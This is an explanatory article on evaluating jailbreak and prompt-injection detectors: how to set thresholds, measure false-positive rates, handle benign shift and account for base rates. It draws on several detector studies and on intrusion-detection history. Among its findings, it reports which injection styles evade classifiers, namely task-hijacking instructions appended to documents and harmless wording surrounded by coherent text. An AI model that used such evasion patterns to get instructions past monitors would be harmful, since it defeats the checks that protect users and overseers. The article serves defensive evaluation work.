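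### How many tests a low rate requires

Once the threshold is fixed, a developer can check the FPR on a fresh set of *n* independent benign inputs. Suppose the detector flags none of them. If its true FPR were *f*, the probability of no alarms would be (1 − *f*)ⁿ. This equals 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three, which medical researchers use for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* describes a formula for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/*n*.

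| FPR to rule out | Tests without an alarm, 95% confidence | Tests without an alarm, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 460 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 46,000 |

Even a detector that meets the requirement can fail such a test. If its true FPR is 0.005%, half the limit in the last row, it has only a 22% chance of processing 30,000 inputs without an alarm. One alarm raises the 95% limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer would need about 47,000 inputs in total to support the same claim. These numbers assume independent inputs, and 30,000 slight variations on 100 prompts would provide much less evidence.

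### Thresholds in two vision-language detectors

Liang and colleagues held out about 100 safe inputs from MM-Vet v2 to set the threshold for Learning to Detect. They chose the 90th percentile, for a nominal FPR of 10%, which gave thresholds of 0.253 on LLaVA, 0.335 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.207 on CogVLM. If those inputs and later ones are exchangeable, the actual FPR follows a Beta distribution and falls between about 5.5% and 15% for nine calibration sets in ten.

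The lenient target explains why the detector looks much better in one of the paper's tests than in another. On LLaVA, it caught none of the MML attacks at an FPR of 1%, but its F1 score on the same attacks was 0.955 with the 90th-percentile threshold. A detector would get that score if it caught all 400 attacks and flagged about 38 of the 400 safe inputs, or 9.5%.

About 100 inputs are too few to set this detector's threshold for a stricter target with any confidence. Moving the threshold to the highest calibration score would give an expected FPR of 1%, with a one-in-twenty chance that the actual FPR is about 3% or more. A target of 0.1% would not be achievable with so few inputs. Even a later test on 400 safe inputs with no alarms would only show that the FPR was below about 0.75%.

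Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, had far more data. Their detector covers jailbreaks and prompt injections in text and images, and it learns from attacks as well as benign inputs. They chose thresholds that flagged at most 0.1% of benign validation inputs, from a collection of more than 15,000. On separate test data, the fully tuned version built on the Phi-3.5 model flagged 0.5% of benign text inputs, five times the limit.

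Sampling error in the threshold is unlikely to explain much of that gap if most of the 15,000 inputs were available to set it. Azov and colleagues caution that their limit is only a rule for choosing settings and that the rate may change with the data. They also used the validation data to choose the layers and the number of neighbours, which can make the validation FPR too low. However, the test was imprecise because it had only about 1,000 benign inputs, text and images together, so 0.5% represents at most about five alarms. A version with less tuning flagged none of the benign images, but with at most about 1,000 images, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the FPR of at least about 0.3%.

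### Repeated checks

All of these rates apply to a single check, but a chat service may check every message, and an agent may check every tool output. If each check has an FPR of *f* and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in *k* checks is

*1 − (1 − f)ᵏ*

With *f* = 0.1% and *k* = 20, the detector would flag 1.98% of harmless conversations, or about one in 50. With 100 checks, it would flag 9.5%.

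Messages in the same conversation are rarely independent. A radiologist who asks about one scan will probably ask about another, and the detector may flag both. This clustering lowers the share of conversations with an alarm but concentrates the alarms on a few users. However dependent the messages are, the share of conversations with an alarm can't exceed *k* times *f*, which is 2% in the first example.

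To keep the false alarm rate for a 20-message conversation at 0.1%, the developer could lower the target for each message to about 0.005%, which would take at least 20,000 calibration messages. The developer could instead calibrate on whole conversations, recording the highest score in each one and setting the threshold from those maximums. This takes at least 999 conversations, which contain about as many messages, but requires no assumption about how messages within a conversation are related. The conversations must be exchangeable, including in length.

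*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* similarly calibrates on whole sequences. Its detector monitors a stream of attack prompts for signs that they come from a new source. The threshold is set using validation streams from known sources, at the lowest value that keeps the share of streams raising an alarm within a set limit. According to the paper, the conformal guarantee applies to one observation at a time, so reusing one calibration set along a stream doesn't guarantee that false alarms stay rare over its whole length.

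Reusing the calibration set causes more trouble when a detector combines p-values. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine them, adds up their logarithms to test whether a group of inputs contains anything unusual. It assumes the p-values are independent, but conformal p-values from a shared calibration set are all slightly too low or all slightly too high. Bates and colleagues calculated how this affects false alarms for large samples with three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs. A test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time would do so 20.5% of the time on average, and at least 71.7% of the time for the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets. They also derived a correction.

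### A frozen threshold under new attacks

A threshold set on benign data doesn't determine how many attacks the detector will catch. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds for three published prompt-injection detectors and kept those thresholds fixed while changing the attacks. The detectors were ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million-parameter and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. All three are classifiers trained on attacks, so their miss rates don't apply to detectors trained only on benign inputs, but their thresholds were set the same way.

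Each detector's threshold was the 0.99 quantile of its scores on 399 harmless standalone prompts, for a nominal false positive rate of 1%. The thresholds were 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021, although the scores are supposed to be probabilities of an attack. With a cutoff of 0.5, which might seem natural for a probability, a prompt would have needed a much higher score to be flagged.

Biswas then measured the share of attacks the detectors missed in four collections. The first contained standalone injections from the same source as the harmless prompts. The second and third used BIPIA documents with an instruction added at the end. Some of these instructions inserted scams or misinformation, while others hijacked the task without harmful content, for example by asking for the answer in emoji or code. The fourth collection contained jailbreaks. A fourth detector, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B,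 judged whether each input was an injection, with its threshold set the same way.

| Attacks missed | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone injections | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% | 31.2% |
| Harmful content in documents | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% | 46.7% |
| Task hijacking in documents | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% | 80.5% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 8.1% |

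The three classifiers missed more than half of the standalone injections even before the attacks changed. At the same threshold, the 86-million-parameter Prompt-Guard-2 missed between 1.0% and 69.3% of the other attacks. Testing on the 399 harmless prompts could not have shown any of these differences.

The harmless inputs changed along with the attacks, so the actual FPR didn't stay at 1%. On BIPIA's harmless documents it was 39.7% for ProtectAI-v2, 14.5% for the larger Prompt-Guard-2, 2.7% for the smaller one, and 0.1% for the Qwen judge. Biswas therefore also reset the three classifiers' thresholds to a 1% FPR on those documents. ProtectAI-v2 then missed 99.3% of the hijacking attacks, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed 96.0%, and the smaller one missed all of them. No threshold could have fixed this, because the classifiers' scores barely separated attacks from harmless documents (AUROC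 0.424, 0.625 and 0.585, in the same order).

The judge's frozen threshold, by contrast, seems to have been too strict for documents, since its FPR was only 0.1%. The judge's AUROC on the hijacking attacks was 0.909, and Biswas concludes that only the threshold was wrong. That is plausible, but a detector with that AUROC could still catch few attacks at an FPR of 1%. Learning to Detect had a higher AUROC on MML and caught none of the MML attacks at that FPR.

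Biswas also found that the missed attacks had scores close to zero. The low thresholds partly explain this, since an attack missed by any of the classifiers must have scored below 0.028. But the missed attacks scored only about 0.001 to 0.007 on average, between a thirtieth and half of the threshold. Sending inputs that score just below the threshold to a human reviewer would therefore catch few of these attacks.

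The classifiers seem to have responded more to harmful wording than to inserted instructions. In a controlled test, ProtectAI-v2 gave harmlessly worded hijacking instructions an average score of 0.523 on their own and 0.070 inside a document. Added length didn't explain the drop, because the instructions scored 0.007 when surrounded by 600 characters of coherent text but 0.600 with the same amount of meaningless padding.

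Many of the missed injections worked. When Biswas ran the document attacks on two Qwen2.5 models, 41% succeeded on the larger model and 43% on the smaller. ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed between 53% and 68% of the successful attacks, and the smaller Prompt-Guard-2 missed at least 97%. All the document attacks came from BIPIA and placed the instruction at the end, so the rates may differ for other documents or positions.

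## Testing on benign inputs of unfamiliar kinds

A false-positive rate measured on one collection of benign inputs applies only to traffic that resembles that collection, as Biswas's results on harmless documents showed. The classifiers in that test had learned from attacks, but a benign-only detector is more prone to this problem because it measures only unfamiliarity.

### The JailDAM retest

Hua and colleagues tested JailDAM on unfamiliar kinds of benign input in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*. They trained the detector, whose anomaly score is an autoencoder's reconstruction error, on 80% of MM-Vet, a benchmark of general questions about images, and ran two tests on the same trained model. The first compared the remaining 20% of MM-Vet with attacks from MM-SafetyBench. The second added two kinds of harmless input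 that the detector had never seen: questions about medical images from the VQA-RAD data set, and text-only instructions from Alpaca, a collection written for training chat models.

| | Familiar benign inputs only | Unfamiliar benign inputs added |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.913 | 0.706 |
| Precision | 94.9% | 56.9% |
| Recall | 97.6% | 94.5% |

The detector still caught nearly all the attacks, but more than four in ten of its alarms were now false. The average reconstruction errors explain the false alarms. The error was 0.099 for familiar benign inputs, 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for medical questions, so the average medical question looked slightly more anomalous than the average attack. The two sets of scores overlapped almost completely, so no threshold could catch most of the attacks and pass most of the medical questions.

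The text-only instructions had low errors, although the training data contained no text-only inputs. Hua and colleagues suggest that this is because the instructions are simpler. A developer therefore can't predict which unfamiliar inputs will cause false alarms just from how different they seem to a person. If harmless text-only inputs have low errors, text-only jailbreaks might too, and the detector would miss them. MM-SafetyBench can't be used to test this because all its attacks include images.

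Recall fell from 97.6% to 94.5%, which suggests that the two tests differed in more than their benign inputs. Recall depends only on the attacks and the threshold, so the fall implies that either the threshold or the sample of attacks changed. If the threshold was higher in the second test, the original threshold would have produced even more false alarms.

### What the fall in precision means

Precision is a poor measure of how much worse the detector became, because it depends on the numbers of attacks and benign inputs in each test. With *A* attacks and *B* benign inputs,

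*precision = A × TPR / (A × TPR + B × FPR)*

Suppose a detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 10%. On 1,000 attacks and 500 benign inputs, it raises 950 correct alarms and 50 false ones, for a precision of 95%. On the same attacks and 7,200 benign inputs of the same kind, it raises 720 false alarms, and its precision drops to 57%. This drop is almost exactly the same as the one in the retest, though here only the number of benign inputs has changed.

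The second test contained more benign inputs than the first, so some of the fall must come from the class mix. Hua and colleagues don't give the sizes of the test sets, so the FPRs can't be worked out from precision and recall alone. But the AUROC sets a lower limit on the FPR, because it is at least TPR × (1 − FPR), the share of attack-benign pairs in which the detector flags the attack and passes the benign input. In the second test, the AUROC was 0.706 and the recall was 94.5%, so the detector must have flagged at least 25% of the benign inputs, whatever the class mix.

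The fall in AUROC is also better evidence of harm than the fall in precision, since AUROC doesn't change when a tester adds more benign inputs of the same kind. But it does depend on the mix of benign kinds the tester chooses, because the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by its share of the benign test inputs. If half the benign inputs were as easy as MM-Vet (0.913) and the detector could only guess on the other half (0.5), the overall AUROC would be about 0.706, as in the retest. If only a tenth of them were that difficult, it would be about 0.87.

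### How a small share of new traffic raises the false-positive rate

The same averaging applies to the FPR of a running service:

*FPR = w₁ FPR₁ + w₂ FPR₂ + … + wₖ FPRₖ*

Here *wₖ* is the share of benign traffic that belongs to kind *k*, and *FPRₖ* is the share of that kind that the detector flags.

Suppose a detector flags 1% of the benign inputs that a service usually receives. The service then becomes popular with radiologists. Their questions make up 2% of benign traffic, and the detector flags 60% of those questions. The overall FPR rises to 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 60%, or about 2.2%, and the radiologists' questions cause more than half of all false alarms. If their share of benign traffic grows to 10%, the FPR reaches 6.9%.

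This is benign shift. Nobody has attacked the service, and neither the detector nor its threshold has changed. The developer could not have predicted the problem from the calibration set, because it contained no radiology questions. Adding more of the old traffic to that set would only have given a more precise estimate of the original 1%.

The overall FPR also doesn't show how unevenly the errors are distributed. An FPR of 2.2% may seem tolerable for the service as a whole, but the radiologists would find the service unusable. The overall FPR in a test may also be very different from the service's. If a third of the benign test inputs were radiology questions, the same detector would have an FPR of about 21% in the test. A developer can calculate the overall FPR for any mix of traffic from the FPR for each kind of input, but not from a single overall FPR.

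### The same problem in network intrusion detection

Security researchers faced this problem long before chat models, with detectors that learned normal network traffic and flagged departures from it. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why such systems were common in research but rare in practice. The title refers to the closed-world assumption, under which a system learns from examples of one class and assigns everything else to the other. The operator of a benign-only detector makes this assumption by treating every flag as an attack.

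Sommer and Paxson argue that machine learning is better at finding things similar to what it has seen than at finding things that are new and malicious. Normal traffic also varies more than people expect. Even within one network, basic properties such as the mix of applications and the length of connections can change greatly within hours. An unusual connection may come from an attack, a new program or a faulty machine, and the operator can't tell which from the anomaly score, a problem Sommer and Paxson call the semantic gap.

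Their remedies include narrowing the task and studying the false alarms closely enough to understand what the detector has learned. They also recommend testing on real traffic from large environments, ideally from several networks. For prompts, the counterpart of a second network would be a second application or group of users. The comparison isn't exact, because a language model's hidden states may carry information about harm that connection lengths do not. But in the retest, a detector whose features came from descriptions of harm also confused new inputs with malicious ones.

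### Tests that reward recognising the data set

Many tests take their benign inputs from one data set and their attacks from others. A detector can then do well by recognising the data set. For example, a detector that scores any input from MM-Vet as 0 and everything else as 1 would reach an AUROC of 1 in the first JailDAM test, although it contains no information about harm and would flag every medical question and every Alpaca instruction.

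For classifiers trained on attacks, this confounding begins during training. Of the 17 data sets in Fomin's evaluation, six contained only attacks and five contained only benign inputs, so any feature that identified one of these data sets also revealed the label. These one-sided data sets were only part of the cause, because even on data sets with substantial numbers of both classes, accuracy was 12.5 points lower when the data set being tested was left out of training. Fomin also tried several standard corrections, including reweighting the examples and balancing the classes, but none closed the gap.

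A detector trained only on benign inputs never sees attacks, so it can't learn to associate a data set with them. The test is still confounded when the attacks come from a different source from the benign inputs, because they also differ in subject, image style and question length. The AUROC doesn't separate the effect of these differences from the effect of harm.

Hua and colleagues looked for this effect by plotting hidden states from LLaVA along the two directions in which they varied most. With the data sets from JailDAM's test, the benign and malicious inputs formed clearly separate groups. When they added more sources, including text-only ones, the groups overlapped. Alpaca's harmless instructions, for example, lay among inputs from FigStep and AdvBench. The plot is only suggestive, because its two directions account for about 22% of the variation in the larger collection, so groups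 that overlap there may be separate in other directions.

A direct check is to replace the attacks with unfamiliar benign inputs. If a detector separates MM-Vet from harmless medical questions about as well as it separates MM-Vet from jailbreaks, its AUROC on the jailbreaks is no evidence that it detects harm. The reconstruction errors of 0.166 and 0.158 suggest that JailDAM would fail this check.

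Another check pairs each benign input with an attack that differs from it only in being harmful. One pair that Hua and colleagues used to choose layers consists of a question about how to snipe the best deals on Shopee, a shopping site, and a question about how to snipe someone there. For prompt injection, a tester can use the same document with and without an inserted instruction. A detector that only recognises the source scores about 0.5 on such pairs. This is a harsh test, though, because real attacks often differ from ordinary traffic in form, and a detector can legitimately use that difference if it also lets unfamiliar harmless inputs through.

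### Why AUROC cannot settle the matter

Even in a well-matched test, a detector can have a high AUROC and a detection rate of zero. Suppose 2% of benign inputs score above every attack, and the other 98% score below every attack. A random attack outscores a random benign input 98% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.98. But a threshold that flags only 1% of benign inputs must lie within the top 2%, above all the attacks, so the detector catches no attacks. If the 2% are medical scans, one unfamiliar group has made the detector useless at that threshold while hardly affecting its AUROC. Learning to Detect failed in nearly this way on MML.

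A simple bound shows how high the AUROC must be to rule this out. The area above the ROC curve is 1 − AUROC. If a detector misses a share 1 − TPR of attacks at a false-positive rate of *f*, it misses at least that share at every lower rate, so these misses alone contribute an area of at least *f* × (1 − TPR). Therefore

*TPR at an FPR of f ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC) / f*

| AUROC | Guaranteed TPR at 5% FPR | At 1% FPR | At 0.1% FPR |
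|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 60% | None | None |
| 0.99 | 80% | None | None |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | None |
| 0.9999 | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

The table shows that an AUROC near 0.99 does not guarantee a high TPR at an FPR of 1%, so Hua and colleagues infer too much from AUROC. They acknowledge that benign requests dominate real traffic, and say that a developer could set the threshold for an FPR below 1%. They then argue that their best detector's AUROC, which approaches 0.99, indicates that the TPR would stay high at such a threshold. That detector, MCD, learns from attacks as well as benign inputs and has an average AUROC of 0.986 on LLaVA.

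Another of their measurements, the area under the precision–recall curve, gives the claim some support. It averages precision over all levels of recall, so it is more sensitive to benign inputs at the very top of the ranking. In their nearly balanced test, it could not exceed about 0.95 if 1% of benign inputs outscored every attack. They report 0.988, which implies a TPR of at least roughly 30% at an FPR of 1%. The true TPR may be much higher, but they don't report it.

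Reaching an FPR of 1% on unfamiliar inputs is a separate problem. Hua and colleagues set MCD's threshold on held-out data from the training sources, to balance false positives against missed attacks, and then tested it on benign inputs from other data sets. It caught 97.2% of attacks on average but flagged 15.2% of benign inputs. Over 20 training runs, the standard deviation was 0.1 percentage points for AUROC and 5.2 points for FPR, so comparing the runs by AUROC alone would have hidden large differences in FPR. The best run had an FPR of 2.8%.

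### Detection at low false-positive rates in four tests

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, measured how far AUROC and TPR at a low FPR diverge. They trained several classifiers on 694 prompts from three public collections of attacks and benign prompts. One classifier used only the frequencies of words and word pairs, and two others were fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa, mid-sized language models widely used to classify text. All of them were trained on attacks as well as benign prompts, so the rates don't apply to benign-only detectors, but the relation between the two measures is relevant to any score.

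They ran one test on held-out prompts from the training sources and three on unfamiliar ones. The first unfamiliar test combined harmful requests from HarmBench with Alpaca's ordinary instructions. In the next, the benign prompts came from NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". The last used a general prompt-injection benchmark from Qualifire. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the TPR at an FPR of 1%, averaged over three training splits:

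| Test | Word frequencies | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sources | 0.896; 27.6% | 0.982; 55.1% | 0.986; 74.4% |
| HarmBench and Alpaca | 0.673; 11.1% | 0.868; 43.6% | 0.854; 33.7% |
| Injections and NotInject | 0.923; 23.2% | 0.834; 11.1% | 0.878; 35.2% |
| Qualifire | 0.743; 3.8% | 0.840; 10.0% | 0.815; 9.8% |

RoBERTa's AUROC was only about 0.03 lower on Qualifire than on HarmBench and Alpaca, but its TPR fell from 43.6% to 10.0%. Detectors can also rank differently on the two measures. On NotInject, the word-frequency classifier had a higher AUROC than DeBERTa but caught fewer attacks. DeBERTa's advantage in attacks caught is uncertain, since its TPR had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points over the three splits.

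Akinrele and Gowda also tested LLM Guard, a security tool for language-model applications, without retraining it. On NotInject, it caught no attacks at an FPR of 1% and 0.3% of them at an FPR of 5%. On Qualifire, it caught 33.3% of attacks at an FPR of 5%, the best result among the detectors they compared. A developer who had tested it only on Qualifire would not have known that it fails on harmless prompts with suspicious wording.

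They attribute the low detection rates largely to poor calibration, meaning that the scores don't match the actual probability of an attack. That explanation doesn't fit their measurements, because they read each TPR from the ROC curve, which depends only on the order of the scores. Rescaling the scores into accurate probabilities would leave each TPR unchanged. The rates are low because a few benign prompts score as more anomalous than most of the attacks.

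Reading the TPR from the ROC curve also overstates the detectors' performance, because it sets the threshold using the test's own benign prompts, while a deployed detector has to use a threshold chosen beforehand. The result for the training sources is especially imprecise because that test had only 40 benign prompts. An FPR of 1% therefore allowed no false alarms, and one high-scoring benign prompt could determine the TPR.

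### A test plan

A developer can test for these failures by removing whole kinds of benign input from the training data, as Fomin did with data sets. For a benign-only detector, the useful groups are the ways in which harmless traffic might change:

- **Domains**, such as medicine, law, programming and computer security, the subject that caused many of the false alarms in *PIDS-Bench*.
- **Languages**, including prompts that mix two languages.
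- **Image types**, such as photographs, medical scans, charts, scanned documents and screenshots.
- **Formats**, such as text alone, text with an image, long conversations and tool outputs.

The developer removes one group at a time from the training data, the calibration set and any data used to choose layers or settings, then refits the detector. The FPR on the missing group shows how often the detector would flag such inputs if they first appeared after deployment. The developer should also include the group in the training data and measure the FPR on new examples from it. If the FPR on scans is 60% when they are left out and 2% when they are included, collecting more scans will help. If it is still 50% when they are included, the representation probably can't distinguish scans from attacks, and the developer needs a different one.

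The developer should report the FPR for every group and the number of inputs used to measure it. A hundred inputs from a group are enough to reveal a severe failure, since 60 alarms would put the FPR between about 50% and 70%. Showing that an FPR is low takes many more inputs. By the rule of three, 300 inputs without an alarm would put a single group's FPR below 1% with 95% confidence. With 20 groups, the developer would need about 600 inputs from each, again without an alarm, to have 95% confidence in all 20 limits at once.

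The attacks should come in the same formats as the benign inputs, so that the detector can't succeed by recognising the format. A test with harmless scans, for example, should include forbidden requests attached to scans. For each kind of attack, the developer should report the TPR at the threshold the service will use. Akinrele and Gowda recommend reporting results separately for short prompts and for harmless prompts with alarming words, because averages hide large differences. In their tests, the leading classifier caught 28.6% of attacks among short prompts at an FPR of 1%. The leading classifier caught none where the harmless prompts were full of words typical of attacks.

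Leaving out groups tests only for changes the developer has thought of, so the plan also needs a test over time. The developer can train on traffic up to a set date, fix the threshold, and measure the FPR in each following month. A random split of the same data would hide changes over time, because it puts inputs from every month into both training and testing.

After launch, the developer can repeat this check without labelling every input. When attacks are rare, nearly all traffic is benign, so the share of all inputs that the detector flags is close to its FPR. If attacks make up at most 0.1% of traffic, the two differ by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Suppose the share of flagged inputs rises from 1% to 3%. Attacks alone could explain that increase only if they had grown to at least 2% of all traffic, so benign shift is the more likely cause. A person reading a sample of the flagged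 inputs can usually identify the new kind of request responsible.

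## Computing false alarms at real traffic volumes

A detector that flags only 1% of harmless requests can still produce ten false alarms for every real one if attacks are rare enough.

### From error rates to precision

Let *π* be the base rate. The attacks that the detector flags make up *π* × TPR of all inputs, and the benign inputs that it flags make up (1 − *π*) × FPR. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a flagged input is an attack is the first amount divided by the sum of the two:

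*precision = π TPR / (π TPR + (1 − π) FPR)*

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and one in a thousand is an attack, the ratio of 999 benign inputs per attack at which *PIDS-Bench* also computes precision. If the detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%, a day's requests divide as follows:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Benign requests | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
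| All requests | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 950/10,940, or 8.7%. The same formula in terms of odds shows where this number comes from:

*precision / (1 − precision) = (π / (1 − π)) × (TPR / FPR)*

Before screening, the odds that a request is an attack are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies them by TPR/FPR, here 95, which gives about 1 to 10.5. The alarm is strong evidence, since it makes an attack 87 times more probable, but the starting probability was so low that most alarms are still false. (A second check on the flagged requests would at least start from 8.7% instead of 0.1%.)

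Catching more attacks would raise precision only slightly, to 9.1% with a perfect TPR. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% would raise it to 48.7%.

### The false-positive rate that a target precision requires

A developer who wants a precision of *P* can solve the formula for the FPR:

*FPR = (π / (1 − π)) × TPR × (1 − P) / P*

At one attack per thousand inputs and a TPR of 95%, a precision of 50% requires an FPR of about 0.095%, and a precision of 90% requires an FPR of about 0.011%. The stricter target needs a calibration set of at least 9,500 benign inputs, because the conformal threshold can't produce any alarms with fewer. By the rule of three, the developer would then need about 28,000 further benign inputs with no alarms to confirm with 95% confidence that the FPR meets this target.

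These figures assume that the TPR stays at 95%, but a stricter threshold usually lowers it. If the TPR fell to 40% at an FPR of 0.095%, the detector would raise 400 true alarms a day against about 950 false ones, and precision would be about 30% instead of 50%. A stricter threshold improves precision only if it reduces false alarms by a larger percentage than true alarms.

The next table shows precision at a TPR of 95% for several base rates:

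| FPR | 1 attack in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.0% | 8.7% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 90.6% | 48.7% | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 48.7% | 8.7% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 48.7% |

If attacks become ten times rarer, the FPR has to fall about tenfold to keep precision the same. If half the alarms are real at a base rate of one in a thousand, fewer than a tenth will be real at one in ten thousand with the same FPR. A developer who doesn't know which base rate applies can't tell which of these results to expect.

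Volume doesn't affect precision, but it determines how many people the false alarms reach. At one attack per thousand, the number of false alarms per day is:

| FPR | 10,000 requests a day | 1 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 9,990 | 30 million |
| 0.1% | 10 | 999 | 3 million |
| 0.01% | 1 | 100 | 300,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 10 | 30,000 |

The last column roughly matches ChatGPT's traffic in 2025. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports about 2.5 billion messages a day by the middle of that year, and Reporter.gr's *OpenAI* gives the company's own figure of more than 3 billion, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users.

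A firm daily total for 2026 is harder to find. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes Daily Habit* reports that OpenAI's models had passed 1 billion active users by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, but gives no total. If each user sent as many messages as in 2025, a billion users would send about 4.3 billion a day. This estimate is rough because the 2025 and 2026 user counts may not measure the same thing.

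### JailDAM at one attack per thousand

On the mixed benchmark in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, JailDAM had a TPR of 70.6%, an FPR of 27.1% and a precision of about 72%. With the same error rates and one attack per thousand requests, a million requests would produce 706 true alarms and 270,729 false ones, a precision of about 0.3%. To reach a precision of 50% at the same TPR, JailDAM would need an FPR of about 0.07%, roughly 380 times lower than measured.

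The 27.1% comes from a benchmark, not from production traffic. Hua and colleagues deliberately drew the benchmark's benign half from varied sources, and a service with narrower traffic might see far fewer false alarms. The calculation shows what those error rates would mean in live traffic, but nobody has shown that a deployed JailDAM would have them.

A false positive rate (FPR) measured on a benchmark can differ greatly from the rate on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that screen a chat model's inputs and outputs and were trained on both harmful and harmless examples. They wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. Yet the paper reports that they did not refuse a significant amount of user traffic, presumably because few users ask chemistry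 questions at that level. If such a system caught 95% of attacks and one input in a thousand were an attack, its precision would be about 6% at the MMLU FPR and 0.4% at the GPQA FPR.

The paper also found that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these questions at the same level of robustness, so it attributes the errors mainly to limited capability. This suggests that scale could help classifiers trained on both kinds of example, but it is weaker evidence that scale would help a benign-only score, since a larger encoder may still place an unfamiliar chemistry question far from the benign training data.

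### Axelsson's argument for intrusion detection

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) works through the same problem for computer networks, where earlier anomaly detectors were meant to catch attacks that nobody had described in advance. The paper starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess a much higher number because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

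He then imagines a small site with a few dozen workstations and one security officer who probably has other duties. Its computers write a million log records a day. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records belong to an intrusion. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. The base rate is 0.002% whether he counts records or events.

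With an FPR of one in 100,000 events, the officer would see about one false alarm a day. Precision would be 66% if the detector caught every intrusion and 58% if it caught 70% of them, so even a large difference in TPR has little effect on precision. With an FPR of one in 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms a day and precision would be around 2%.

Axelsson also thought that frequent false alarms would teach the officer to ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to investigate. He knew of no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. They suggested that most people would lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. He therefore concluded that a site should compare its number of false alarms with the number of intrusions it expects to detect, not with the number of harmless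 events.

Most published detectors fell short of Axelsson's standard. Several had FPRs between ten and a thousand times too high, at which only between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would be real. Two detectors that modelled sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, came close to the requirement, but Axelsson warned that these results were based on a single way of selecting data.

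Axelsson also noticed a problem in a large evaluation sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The detectors caught far fewer unfamiliar attacks than familiar ones, but their FPRs did not rise. He suspected that this was because the testers had changed the attacks but not the background traffic. If so, the evaluation could not have measured how the detectors would treat unfamiliar harmless activity. He could not check because US export rules kept him from getting the data.

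Axelsson acknowledges two weak points in his argument. He assumes the base rate, though his assumption is plausible. He also treats each attack as a single event, but an intruder using a stolen account may leave traces in hundreds of records, giving the detector many chances to catch the attack. A one-message jailbreak fits the single-event assumption well, while an attack that unfolds over a long conversation is more like the stolen account.

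Low base rates also make the absence of an alarm look more reassuring than it is. In the million-request example, only about one in 19,800 passed requests is an attack, but 99.9% of passed requests would be harmless even if the detector caught no attacks.

### Packets and command lines

Two decades later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that researchers were still treating rates near 1% as low. He estimated how many analysts such a detector would need if it screened network traffic packet by packet:

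1. A large network receives 2.5 terabytes a day, a figure from 2011. At about 870 bytes per packet, that is roughly 120 million packets an hour.
2. If 0.37% of the packets cause false alarms, which he considers close to the best published results, there are about 443,000 false alarms an hour.
3. An analyst can examine 12 alerts an hour, so each shift needs about 37,000 analysts.

With four shifts, the total is nearly 148,000. Erbacher says only the order of magnitude matters, but the estimate is close to a worst case. It assumes that an analyst examines every flagged packet separately, although a single harmless download could produce thousands of similar alarms. He accepts that counting by session would give a less severe estimate. He also cites an industry survey in which 37% of security executives received more than 10,000 alerts a month. Of those alerts, 52% were false and 64% were redundant.

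Some researchers reply that analysts can dismiss most false alarms at a glance. Erbacher objects that nobody had tested this, and argues that researchers should study false positives as closely as detected attacks. For a prompt detector, they would report which kinds of harmless request cause false alarms and how easily a reviewer can recognise them as harmless.

His review also found that papers use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of benign inputs that the detector flags, the share of alarms that are false, or the share of attacks that the detector misses. In the million-request example, these are 1%, 91.3% and 5%, so a reader who confuses them could misjudge the workload. Accuracy is also a poor measure. The detector in the example classifies 99.0% of requests correctly, but a program that never flags anything would classify 99.9% correctly.

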